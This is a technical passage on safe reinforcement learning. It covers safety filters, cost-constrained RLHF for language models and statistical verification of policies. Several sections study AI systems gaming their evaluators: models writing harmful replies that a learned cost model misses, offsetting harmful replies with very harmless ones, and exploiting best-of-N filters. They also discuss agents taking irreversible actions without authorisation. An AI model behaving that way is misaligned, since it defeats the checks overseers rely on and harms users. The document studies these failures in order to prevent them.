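Here a is the direction in which the score rises fastest, c is the required level, σ is the disagreement between the networks, and λ sets the weight given to that disagreement. With a single motor command, a = 2, c = 0.6 and u₀ = 0.1, the requirement is 2u ≥ 0.6. If the networks agree, the filter raises the command from 0.1 to 0.3, which meets the requirement exactly. If σ = 2 and λ = 1, it raises the command only to 0.2. Disagreement lowers the predicted safety but also weakens the correction. These effects oppose each other in unfamiliar states, where the robot may need the filter most.

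Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and then tested it with pushes, noisy actions and uneven terrain. It succeeded more often than robots trained with PPO alone or with PPO and a learned filter that looks one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and too cautious under unfamiliar conditions. These tests used the trained robot with its filter on, so they are evidence of robustness but not of fewer falls during training.

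### How filters fail

A critic that has seen too few failures gives low risk estimates right up to a failure, so the filter stays inactive. In the block task, Recovery RL worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 20,000, but did much worse with fewer. The designer can check for this problem by recording the critic's output before each failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic's risk estimate had been high enough to trigger the recovery policy, which then failed, so more examples of danger might not have helped. They suggest that the critic could be used to call a human supervisor in such cases.

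If the threshold is too strict, the filter replaces most of the agent's actions, so the agent rarely fails but also stops making progress. This can persist because the agent never collects data on the blocked actions. A competent agent also has a low failure count, so the designer should also track the return and the share of actions that the filter replaces.

A policy can also come to depend on its filter. Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated half-cheetah that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A filter that checked only the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but once they removed it, the policy was consistently unsafe. They think the filter left some states with no allowed action, so the second step of their proof would not hold. Policies trained with a filter that planned several steps ahead stayed safe after it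 was removed.

Recovery RL's relabelling carries a similar risk, since the task policy can earn rewards by proposing dangerous actions and letting the recovery policy replace them. The designer should either keep the filter after training or discourage the policy from relying on it. SAILR's penalty does the latter, and Ju and colleagues add a loss for the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. Running the trained policy in a simulator with and without its filter shows whether it depends on the filter.

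### What a guarantee requires

Two environments can look identical at the start even though the left door is fatal in one and the right door is fatal in the other. If the agent has to choose a door and has no other information, no algorithm can be safe in both. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) makes the same point about random exploration, where an agent has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable.

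Their method starts from a safe but mediocre policy and adds small random changes to its actions. The agent stores the situations it knows and returns to the original policy when it gets too far from all of them. Without the random changes, it would stay safe but never improve. The method assumes that similar states are similarly safe, but Mitta and colleagues point out that this is not always true. For example, the car at speed 3 can stop safely from one distance but cannot avoid a crash from one cell closer.

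Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the required knowledge more precisely. The designer must have a model of the dynamics with a known limit B on its error, and at least one policy that meets the cost budget with room to spare under every model within that limit. Their algorithm draws M possible models and accepts only policies that meet the constraint in all of them. To be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that at least one sample is close to the truth, it needs:

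M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ)))

where k is the number of state variables and φ depends on how close the sample must be. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, this is about 66,000 models for two state variables and 1.45 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

Even this guarantee, which holds with high probability, limits only the expected cost of each episode. It cannot rule out violations, because the initial policy's expected cost must be strictly below the budget and costs are never negative, so the budget must be above zero. To rule out violations, a designer must know which states are unsafe, how large disturbances can get, and how far the real dynamics can differ from the model. The agent must also start in a state from which a known backup policy is safe under all those disturbances and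 model errors, and the filter may allow only actions that keep the agent in such states.

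## Applying cost limits to language models

Researchers who train language models under a cost limit have to learn the cost from human judgements. A program can check whether a robot has fallen, but nobody has a comparable test for whether text is harmful.

### A reply as an episode

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The parts of a CMDP correspond to this process as follows:

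| Part of the CMDP | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | The token joins the text, with no randomness |
| End of the episode | An end marker or a length limit |
| Reward | A learned helpfulness score, usually for the finished reply |
| Cost | A learned harmfulness score |
| Unsafe state | A harmful reply |

Many methods simplify the problem further by treating the whole reply as one action, so each episode is a single decision. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the sequence of tokens and learns the constraints from data, because they depend too much on context to write by hand.

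Failures during training matter less for a language model than for a physical robot, since a harmful reply reaches only a scoring program or a paid annotator. But the cost is harder to interpret. If it were 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, the expected cost would equal the probability of a harmful reply, by Proposition 4.1. A learned cost can take any value, including negative values for harmless replies, so a limit on its average doesn't limit that probability.

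### Safe RLHF

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer.

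In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first marked each reply as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of replies once for each quality. They agreed with each other in 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

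The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, with the loss:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here y₁ is the more harmful reply of the pair, s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The first term trains the model to rank replies, and the other two set zero as the border between safe and harmful. For example, if a harmful reply scores 2 and a safe one −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31.

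Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and trained with a version of PPO-Lagrangian. Their multiplier update works on the logarithm, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ × (average cost − budget)

If λ = 1, α = 0.01 and the average cost is 5 above the budget, λ rises to 1.05. The budget was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. As in ordinary RLHF, training also penalized the model for drifting far from its starting point.

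After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators, who also rated the final model as more helpful. This is early work on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and it covers only single questions and answers. The improvement also can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round brought new human labels, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. In a separate comparison that better isolates the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

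*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also take images.

### Safe replies that pay for harmful ones

A limit on average cost has a worse loophole with language models than in the robot tasks. A robot's cost is never negative, so the lowest cost a safe episode can have is zero. But a very harmless reply can score −10, so the model can write another reply that scores +5 and still average −2.5. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and calls the effect "safety compensation".

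Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(0, C), so harmless replies can't offset harmful ones in the average. In each batch, replies that the cost model scores as safe train the language model only to be helpful, while the others also train it to reduce the cost. RePO sets a budget of zero for the average of max(0, C), which is met only if no reply is harmful. The penalty's weight λ can then only rise, and Peng and colleagues cap it to keep it from growing too fast.

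They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
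| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The fifth row shows the loophole in practice. The average cost was far below zero, yet 23% of replies were harmful according to the same cost model. RePO reduced this to 8.5%, a large improvement but still far from safety on every prompt.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) makes a similar comparison in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example replies without reinforcement learning. Limiting the average raised the probability of refusing unsafe prompts but left more variation between prompts than limiting every training sample did. With a limit on every sample, 96.6% of replies were harmless.

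### Limits on the tail of the costs

Other methods focus on improving the worst replies. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the CVaR version of RLHF, which maximises the average reward of the worst fraction α of replies. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such training avoided toxic text better than ordinary RLHF, but with slightly less fluent output. The disadvantage is that simple sampling wastes most replies. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if α is 1%, it discards 99 of every 100. That paper's method deliberately generates low-reward replies more often, so that training includes more examples of rare failures.

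Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the original model. Their method, RAD, requires:

∫ w(u) × max(0, F₀⁻¹(u) − F⁻¹(u)) du ≥ κ, from u = 0 to 1

F₀⁻¹(u) and F⁻¹(u) are the u-quantiles of cost for the original and the new model, κ is the required improvement, and w sets how much each quantile counts. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles gives a limit on CVaR.

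The choice of w can determine whether a new model passes the test. Suppose every reply of the original model costs 0, while the new model's replies cost −30 half the time and +5 otherwise. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which satisfies κ = 10 although half the replies have become harmful. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the improvement is zero and the new model fails. Because quantiles that get worse count as zero and are not subtracted, the equal-weight version is looser than the matching limit on the mean. Chittepu and colleagues observe that such deteriorations usually fade as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

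The results on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, fit this reading. The cost model classified 97% of replies as safe with CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF and 92% with equal weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but, as designed, a lower cost in the tail. Its replies also scored lower for helpfulness. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, the CVaR version won 29% of comparisons and lost 25%. These figures varied by about 7 points across three training runs, so the test shows no clear difference.

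### A safety test on held-out prompts

The average cost of a model on its training prompts may look better than it is, because training has adapted the model to them. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
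2. Train under a stricter limit than necessary, by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
3. Generate replies to the m test prompts and calculate an upper bound on the average cost: mean + t × (standard deviation)/√m. Release the model only if the bound is within the limit.

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence. Suppose the mean cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10, the limit is 0 and the required confidence is 90%. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the model passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is −0.5 + 1.29 = 0.79, so the method returns "No Solution Found". The designer can then go back to an earlier model.

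In this example, the method has at most a 10% chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit. But the limit still applies to the average learned cost, so safe replies can offset harmful ones. The proof also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but people trying to get harmful replies will change theirs.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 90% confidence, the method never released a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be only 4%, so this is reasonable support for the claim. However, every trained model passed the test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting a bad one. In a single trial with a larger model, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest.

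The probability of a harmful reply is harder to estimate than the average score. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that there are far too many possible replies to calculate this probability exactly, and that harmful replies from a well-trained model are so rare that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero.

### Tracking a budget while writing

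Some methods leave the model unchanged and control how it generates text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) generates several replies and chooses the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost, after setting λ on a small set of prompts. This again limits only the expected cost.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the idea behind Sauté RL, so that the limit covers each reply. Their program, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining budget z to the state:

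zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ, with z₀ = d

Costs here are never negative, so a harmless sentence can't restore the budget. Once the budget is used up, a large penalty replaces the task score.

InferenceGuard samples several continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the best and repeats. A small critic network reads the language model's internal state and predicts whether the finished reply will stay within budget and how good it will be. If the critic predicts that the reply will exceed the budget, InferenceGuard applies the penalty to that continuation. If no continuation looks safe, it tries again without the tokens used in the failed attempts.

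According to a theorem in the paper, the optimal policy for this modified problem keeps every reply within the budget with probability 1 ("almost surely") if that policy has a finite cost. The program only approximates that policy with a limited number of samples. On Alpaca-7B, it kept 91.04% of replies within the budget, so about one in 11 exceeded it. On Beaver-7B-v3, which had already gone through Safe RLHF, it kept 100% within the budget. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

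Harm in a reply may not accumulate the way fuel use does. Many slightly rude sentences might use up the reply's budget, while one dangerous instruction might fit within it. The budget makes sense only if the cost model gives such an instruction a cost above d.

### Exploiting the cost model

All these methods depend on a cost model that makes mistakes. In *Safe RLHF*, the first cost model classified 95.6% of test replies correctly. After the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harm, the second and third were right on only about 85%. An improvement from 93% to 97% safe replies is therefore smaller than a typical cost model's error rate.

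The accuracy on ordinary replies also understates the problem, because training steers the model towards replies that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes how a model can learn to write repetitive or wordy replies that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. In the same way, a model may learn to write harmful replies that the cost model fails to detect. Peng and colleagues had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully to keep their models from producing meaningless text with good scores.

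Selecting from many replies can have the same effect. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies programs that generate N replies, remove those that a learned filter rejects and return the remaining reply with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, pass the filter and have higher rewards than all the others. With N = 1, the user gets a harmful reply 1% of the time. With N = 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the filter is just as accurate.

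An independent judge helps to detect this. GPT-4 rated 72% of RePO's replies on Alpaca-7B as safe, compared with 96% for the cost model. Part of the gap arises because GPT-4 judged replies to a partly different set of prompts. But both judges ranked the three versions of Alpaca-7B in the same order, which suggests that RePO's advantage is real even if its absolute safety rate is uncertain.

### Agents that use tools

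A language model that can delete files, send money or change a database is closer to the robot tasks. An irreversible action without permission resembles a terminal failure. A program can often detect such an action without a learned cost model, so a designer could limit its probability directly. Little published evidence exists on agents trained under such a limit, and the closest work takes other approaches.

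*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) adds a controller to an agent whose weights stay fixed. At each decision, the controller chooses a type of action, such as asking the user for information or making a change that cannot be undone. It learns from trials of different actions from the same situation, and it estimates the probability that an irreversible action will go through without the required authorisation. This works much like a safety filter. However, the controller maximises a single expected utility that includes this probability so, as with a fixed penalty, the designer doesn't set the failure rate directly.

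Evaluations have separated the two aims more. *AgentBoundary* (2026) records whether an agent proposes or carries out a forbidden side effect, and separately whether it gives up when a safe way to finish the task still exists. This is close to a reach-avoid problem, and it prevents an agent from looking safe just by refusing everything. *LCO* (2026) instead asks a language model to judge the agent's actions, and to prioritize avoiding harmful or irreversible changes when the task involves system operations. Those tests simulate the environment's responses, and the judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as a learned cost model.

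Even an agent trained under a CMDP would need a check before each irreversible action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots and language-model planners, notes that a limit on expected cost cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. For example, an agent could meet a 0.1% limit on wrongful deletions and still delete a database in one task out of 1,000.

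## Verifying the trained policy

A limit of 0.1% on wrongful deletions is little use unless someone can check that the trained agent meets it. The training algorithm's guarantees are not enough, because they usually assume exact values or gradients that a neural network doesn't have. The simplest check is to run the agent many times and count its failures. This works for any policy but reveals little about rare failures. A mathematical proof covers every situation in a model of the environment, including the rare ones, but the real environment may differ from the model.

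### Counting failures

The designer first fixes the policy, the distribution of start states and the definition of failure. The policy includes any safety filter, and if the agent will act without random exploration in use, it must do so in the tests too. Suppose that k of N independent episodes end in failure. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true failure probability is the value p that solves:

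P(k or fewer failures in N episodes, given p) = δ

The confidence is 1 − δ. With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, so:

p = 1 − δ^(1/N)

After 100 clean episodes, the number that Tetteh and Fleming ran per policy, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%. A claim of 0.1% needs 2,995 clean episodes, and more if any of them fail:

| Claimed limit on risk | Episodes needed with no failures | With 1 failure | With 2 failures |
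|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The confidence level describes how reliable the test is. A policy with a 3% risk of failure per episode completes 100 episodes without a failure less than 5% of the time. The more familiar margin of error, which assumes a normal distribution, is useless here because it gives a range from 0% to 0% when there are no failures. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the exact bound as a safe default for pass-or-fail results.

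By this formula, the lunar robot's 5,000 simulated episodes without a hard violation support the claim that its risk of one is below 0.06%. Jang and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting with their almond-pouring arm, and even 20 trials without a failure would not rule out a risk of 14%.

The episodes must be independent. If a deterministic policy starts from ten positions in a deterministic simulator, repeating each run ten times still gives only ten tests. The designer also needs fresh episodes after choosing among several policies. If 20 policies each have a 3% risk of failure per episode, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them completes 100 episodes without failing, and the designer would probably pick that one.

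### Twelve policies under test

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) applied the exact bound to 12 policies they had trained with four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They ran 10,000 episodes per policy and test condition. An episode counted as a failure if the robot missed its goal or its cost exceeded 100, so a policy could not pass by keeping the robot still. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

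Only two policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. A third TRPO-Lagrangian policy, for the Car robot, failed in 4.60% of episodes. On its own, this result gives an upper bound of about 4.9% on the failure rate. But GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine noise settings and wanted 90% confidence in all nine bounds at once, so they allowed each bound only a 10%/9 = 1.1% chance of being wrong. This Bonferroni correction raised the bound to 5.10%, so the policy did not pass.

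The definition of failure affected the results much more than the statistics did. The Lagrangian agents had trained with a cost budget of 25, but the test allowed a cost of 100. For the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on the Point robot, under small bounded disturbances, the average upper bound on the probability of failure was 3.3% with a cost limit of 100, 19.9% at 50 and 47.5% at 25.

The test conditions mattered just as much. Random noise in this robot's actions had little effect, but mild noise in its observations raised its failure rate from 2.9% to 38.9%. Each algorithm had only one training run per task, so the results apply to these 12 policies and not to the algorithms in general.

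Bounds on an average cost are much looser than bounds on a failure rate. The same Point policy had a mean cost of 29.3, but the upper bound was still 44.3 after 10,000 episodes. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of episodes and the range of possible costs. That range is wide here because the cost of a single episode could reach 1,000.

GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes gradually, as long as the policy still has a chance of passing. This saves effort but lowers the confidence unless the tester corrects for it. To show with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing the 45-episode test, but about an 18% chance of passing overall if the tester continues to 77 and then 105 episodes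 whenever the policy has not yet passed.

### Searching for rare failures

As a policy improves, ordinary tests produce fewer failures to learn from, which He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, call the "curse of rarity". Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then corrects for the change. If a condition x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the tests, the estimate is:

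risk ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failed episodes

Suppose that one episode in 1,000 has a strong gust of wind, and that a robot falls in half of those episodes and never otherwise. Its risk of falling is 0.05% per episode, so 1,000 ordinary episodes contain 0.5 falls on average. If the tester adds a gust to half of the 1,000 episodes, about 250 end in a fall. Each fall has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which gives the correct estimate of 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.05%. Ordinary testing would need about 670,000 episodes for the same precision.

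The method is less reliable for failures the tester did not expect. Suppose the robot also falls in one calm episode out of 2,000, which doubles its true risk to 0.1%. There is a 78% chance that none of the 500 calm test episodes ends in a fall, in which case the estimate stays near 0.05%. If one episode does, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.25%.

According to *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025), the tests must at least be able to produce every condition that leads to a failure. This example meets that requirement but is still unreliable, because the tests produce calm conditions too rarely. The problem gets worse when the tester changes the probabilities at every step, since the weights multiply. If the tests halve the chance of calm air at each of 20 steps, an episode that is calm throughout has a weight of 2²⁰, or about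 a million.

Other methods search for failures without estimating how common they are. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of them to a commercial self-driving truck system. One, adaptive stress testing, trains an adversary to find likely disturbances that cause a failure. The other trains a generative model to produce such disturbances. Both found failures where ordinary random testing found none.

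A failure found this way proves that the policy can fail, but a search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the policy is safe. Searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out. The adversary may also be weak. The Point robot that failed 38.9% of the time with noisy observations had passed all nine tests that GS and colleagues called adversarial, with failure rates of about 3%.

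### Checking a safety critic against failures

To check whether a safety critic's output can be read as a probability of failure, the designer runs the final policy in new episodes. In each episode, the designer records the critic's output at one random step and whether a failure followed. Several steps from one episode would share the same outcome and so would not be independent. The designer then groups similar outputs and compares each group's average prediction with its observed failure rate.

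Suppose the critic predicts a risk of about 2% for each of 1,000 of these states, and 50 of them lead to a failure. The exact 95% interval for the true rate is 3.7% to 6.5%, so the critic underestimates their risk by about half or more. The outcome counted must be the quantity the critic predicts. For a critic with a horizon of 25 steps, only failures within 25 steps count. For a discounted critic, a failure after n steps counts as γⁿ instead of 1. This check doesn't apply to a worst-margin safety value, because that value is a distance, not a probability.

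Besides calibration, the designer should check that states with higher critic outputs lead to failure more often. If 1% of states lead to a failure, a critic that outputs 1% for every state is perfectly calibrated, but a safety filter could not use it to decide which actions to block.

Ju et al. plot their critic's output for an example run and report that the estimated safety drops before failures. This is evidence that the critic gives useful warnings, but it does not show that 90 out of 100 robots survive when the critic predicts a 90% chance of survival. He et al. describe their risk score as a ranking rather than a calibrated probability, because they train it on a rebalanced mixture of failures and successes. Jang et al. warn that their score may overestimate safety while the policy is still changing, so a check made halfway through training does not verify the final policy.

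*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee. The simplest version takes the highest warning score from each successful run in a set. With 99 runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest of the 99 scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then triggers the alarm at most 5% of the time. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. Limiting missed failures in the same way would require a set of failed runs.

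### Probabilistic model checking

If the environment has a finite model with known probabilities, a program can calculate the risk instead of estimating it from episodes. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how to do this with Storm, a probabilistic model checker, and COOL-MC, a tool that connects Storm to trained policies. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action there, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for every new state. The result is a Markov chain that contains only the states the policy can reach. Storm then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, up to a small numerical error.

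Take the small grid with the slippery floor, and suppose that an attempt to move right from the top middle cell succeeds with probability 0.8, drops the agent into the hazard with probability 0.1 and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. The risk x of this cell satisfies:

x = 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × x + 0.8 × 0

So x = 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. The agent always passes through this cell, so the starting state has the same risk. The policy therefore violates a 10% limit on the probability of entering the hazard, although each attempt has a risk of exactly 10%.

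Storm can also compute the best result that any policy could achieve. In this grid, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal safely is 88.9%, which the trained policy already achieves. More training can't improve this, so the designer would have to fix the floor to raise it.

The slip probability of 0.1 has to come from measurements. If the designer saw 10 slips in 100 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval is 4.9% to 17.6%. If the 10% chance of staying in place is treated as known, the risk could be anywhere between 5.4% and 19.6%. An interval MDP uses such ranges in place of single probabilities, so the checker can report the worst case. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that Storm supports these models. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of exact interval to an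 agent's perception errors, so that the range of models contains the true one with a chosen confidence. The final claim then holds only with that confidence, even though the calculation is exact.

The main practical limit is the number of states. In 2026, Rao and colleagues exactly solved their sliding-object problem, which had 60,379 states, and model checkers can handle considerably more. But a robot with 12 state variables, each divided into ten ranges, has up to a trillion states. Lin and colleagues reduced a Safety-Gymnasium car task to 170 states before calculating its risk. This coarse model treats all positions in a cell as the same state, so the calculated risk is exact for the model but not for the simulated car.

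### Certificates for continuous systems

A system with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so no program can list them. A barrier function B can prove a limit on the risk without a list. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- B(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state
- E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s) in every other state, where s′ is the next state under the policy

The probability of ever entering an unsafe state from s₀ is then at most B(s₀). If the process stops at the first failure, the third condition ensures that the expected value of B never rises above its starting value. (Such a quantity is called a supermartingale.) If the agent eventually fails with probability 0.2, this expected value must reach at least 0.2 × 1, so B(s₀) must be at least 0.2. The true risk is the smallest function that meets all three conditions.

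When noise never stops, the third condition is often impossible to meet everywhere. A common relaxation lets the average rise by a small constant c per step:

E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s) + c

The risk within T steps is then at most B(s₀) + cT.

Suppose that a controller halves a vehicle's distance from the centre of a lane at each step, so that s′ = 0.5s + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The vehicle leaves the lane if s reaches 1 or −1. With B(s) = s², the expected next value of B is 0.25s² + 0.0001, so the condition holds with c = 0.0001. From s₀ = 0.1, the risk over 100 steps is at most 0.01 + 100 × 0.0001 = 2%. The true risk is practically zero, because the noise would have to push the vehicle almost 90 standard deviations off course. Jang and colleagues criticise such bounds in general because they can be overly conservative.

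#### How a verifier checks the conditions

In the lane example, a line of algebra proves the condition for every s. When the policy and B are neural networks, a program has to prove it. One way is to test the condition at a grid of points, then use a limit on how fast the functions can change to cover the states between them.

This requires some slack, so let c be 0.0002 instead. The left side of the condition minus the right side is then −0.75s² − 0.0001. This difference is never above −0.0001, and inside the lane it changes by at most 1.5 per unit of s. With 15,000 evenly spaced points, every state is within 0.000067 of a tested point, so the difference can rise by at most 0.0001 between points, too little to make it positive. The condition therefore holds everywhere, but the bound on the risk is looser, at 3% instead of 2%.

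The same spacing in six dimensions would take about 10²⁵ points. Practical verifiers use large cells where the condition holds by a wide margin and subdivide only where it is harder to verify, but the computation still grows very quickly with the number of state variables. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the designer can add it to the training data and retrain the certificate, but a learned certificate is not a proof until it passes verification.

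*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together, for systems that move in continuous time with random noise. Such a certificate is usually a function of the system's state whose value is at most 1 at the start and at least β in unsafe states, and falls on average until the system reaches the goal. The certificate proves that the system reaches its goal without a failure with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so proving a 95% chance of success requires β = 20.

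#### Value functions as certificates

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that ordinary reinforcement learning can supply a certificate. Suppose that a policy reaches its goal with probability 1. The designer sets a reward of 1 for each step in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and defines:

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s)

W is never negative, because V^π can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). If the expected time to reach the goal is at most H steps from every state, W falls on average by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step outside the goal, which is 0.0091 for γ = 0.99 and H = 10. W can't keep falling at this rate without becoming negative, so the policy must reach the goal. The paper extends the argument to every requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express rules such as "always avoid the hazard" or "keep returning to the charger".

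However, these certificates cover only requirements that a policy meets with probability 1, so a policy with a 0.1% risk of failure can't have one, even if that risk is acceptable. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a grid world, where they could solve the Bellman equations and confirm the results with a model checker. The theory also covers continuous systems, but a neural network only approximates the value function, so a verifier would still have to check that the conditions hold.

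### Filters with a risk-sensitive condition

A safety filter can rely on a similar argument for one step at a time, whether it runs during learning or afterwards. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first train a backup policy that minimises the expected discounted cost V(s), where every unsafe state has at least a certain cost. They then find a limit L such that every state with V(s) ≤ L is safe. The filter chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies:

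(1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))] ≤ ξ, where ξ is below L

The left side is the exponential utility from the chapter on tail risk, applied to the next state's cost, and a larger β makes the filter more cautious. The condition limits the chance of leaving the safe region at the next step:

P(V(s′) > L) ≤ exp(β(ξ − L))

This holds because exp(β(V − L)) is never negative and is above 1 whenever V exceeds L, so its average is at least the probability that V exceeds L.

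With L = 10, ξ = 8 and β = 3, the limit is e⁻⁶, or 0.25% per step, which guarantees only an 8% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a 99% chance would require a β of about 5.8. If β is too large, no action satisfies the filter's condition.

The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows how likely each possible version of the dynamics is. Multiplying the per-step probabilities assumes that model errors are independent from one step to the next, but some errors persist, such as when a robot is heavier than expected.

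Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Half-Cheetah with a speed limit and an uncertain body mass. A larger β or a smaller ξ reduced both violations and reward. At permissive settings, the robot broke the limit about as often as without the filter, though by less. The guarantee did not strictly apply, because the program enforced the condition through a penalty. The program also estimated the exponential average from 100 sampled environments, and an outcome with a probability of 0.25% is missing from 78% of such sets of 100.

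### The model and the unsafe set

Model checkers, certificates and filters of this kind all depend on how well the model matches the world. Physical trials can show that a model is wrong. If a proof gives a risk of at most 0.1% per trial and the robot fails in 3 of 100 trials, the model is almost certainly wrong, since the chance of 3 or more failures would be at most about 0.015%. Trials without failures are much weaker evidence that the model is right. A robot with a risk of 1%, ten times the proven limit, completes 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time.

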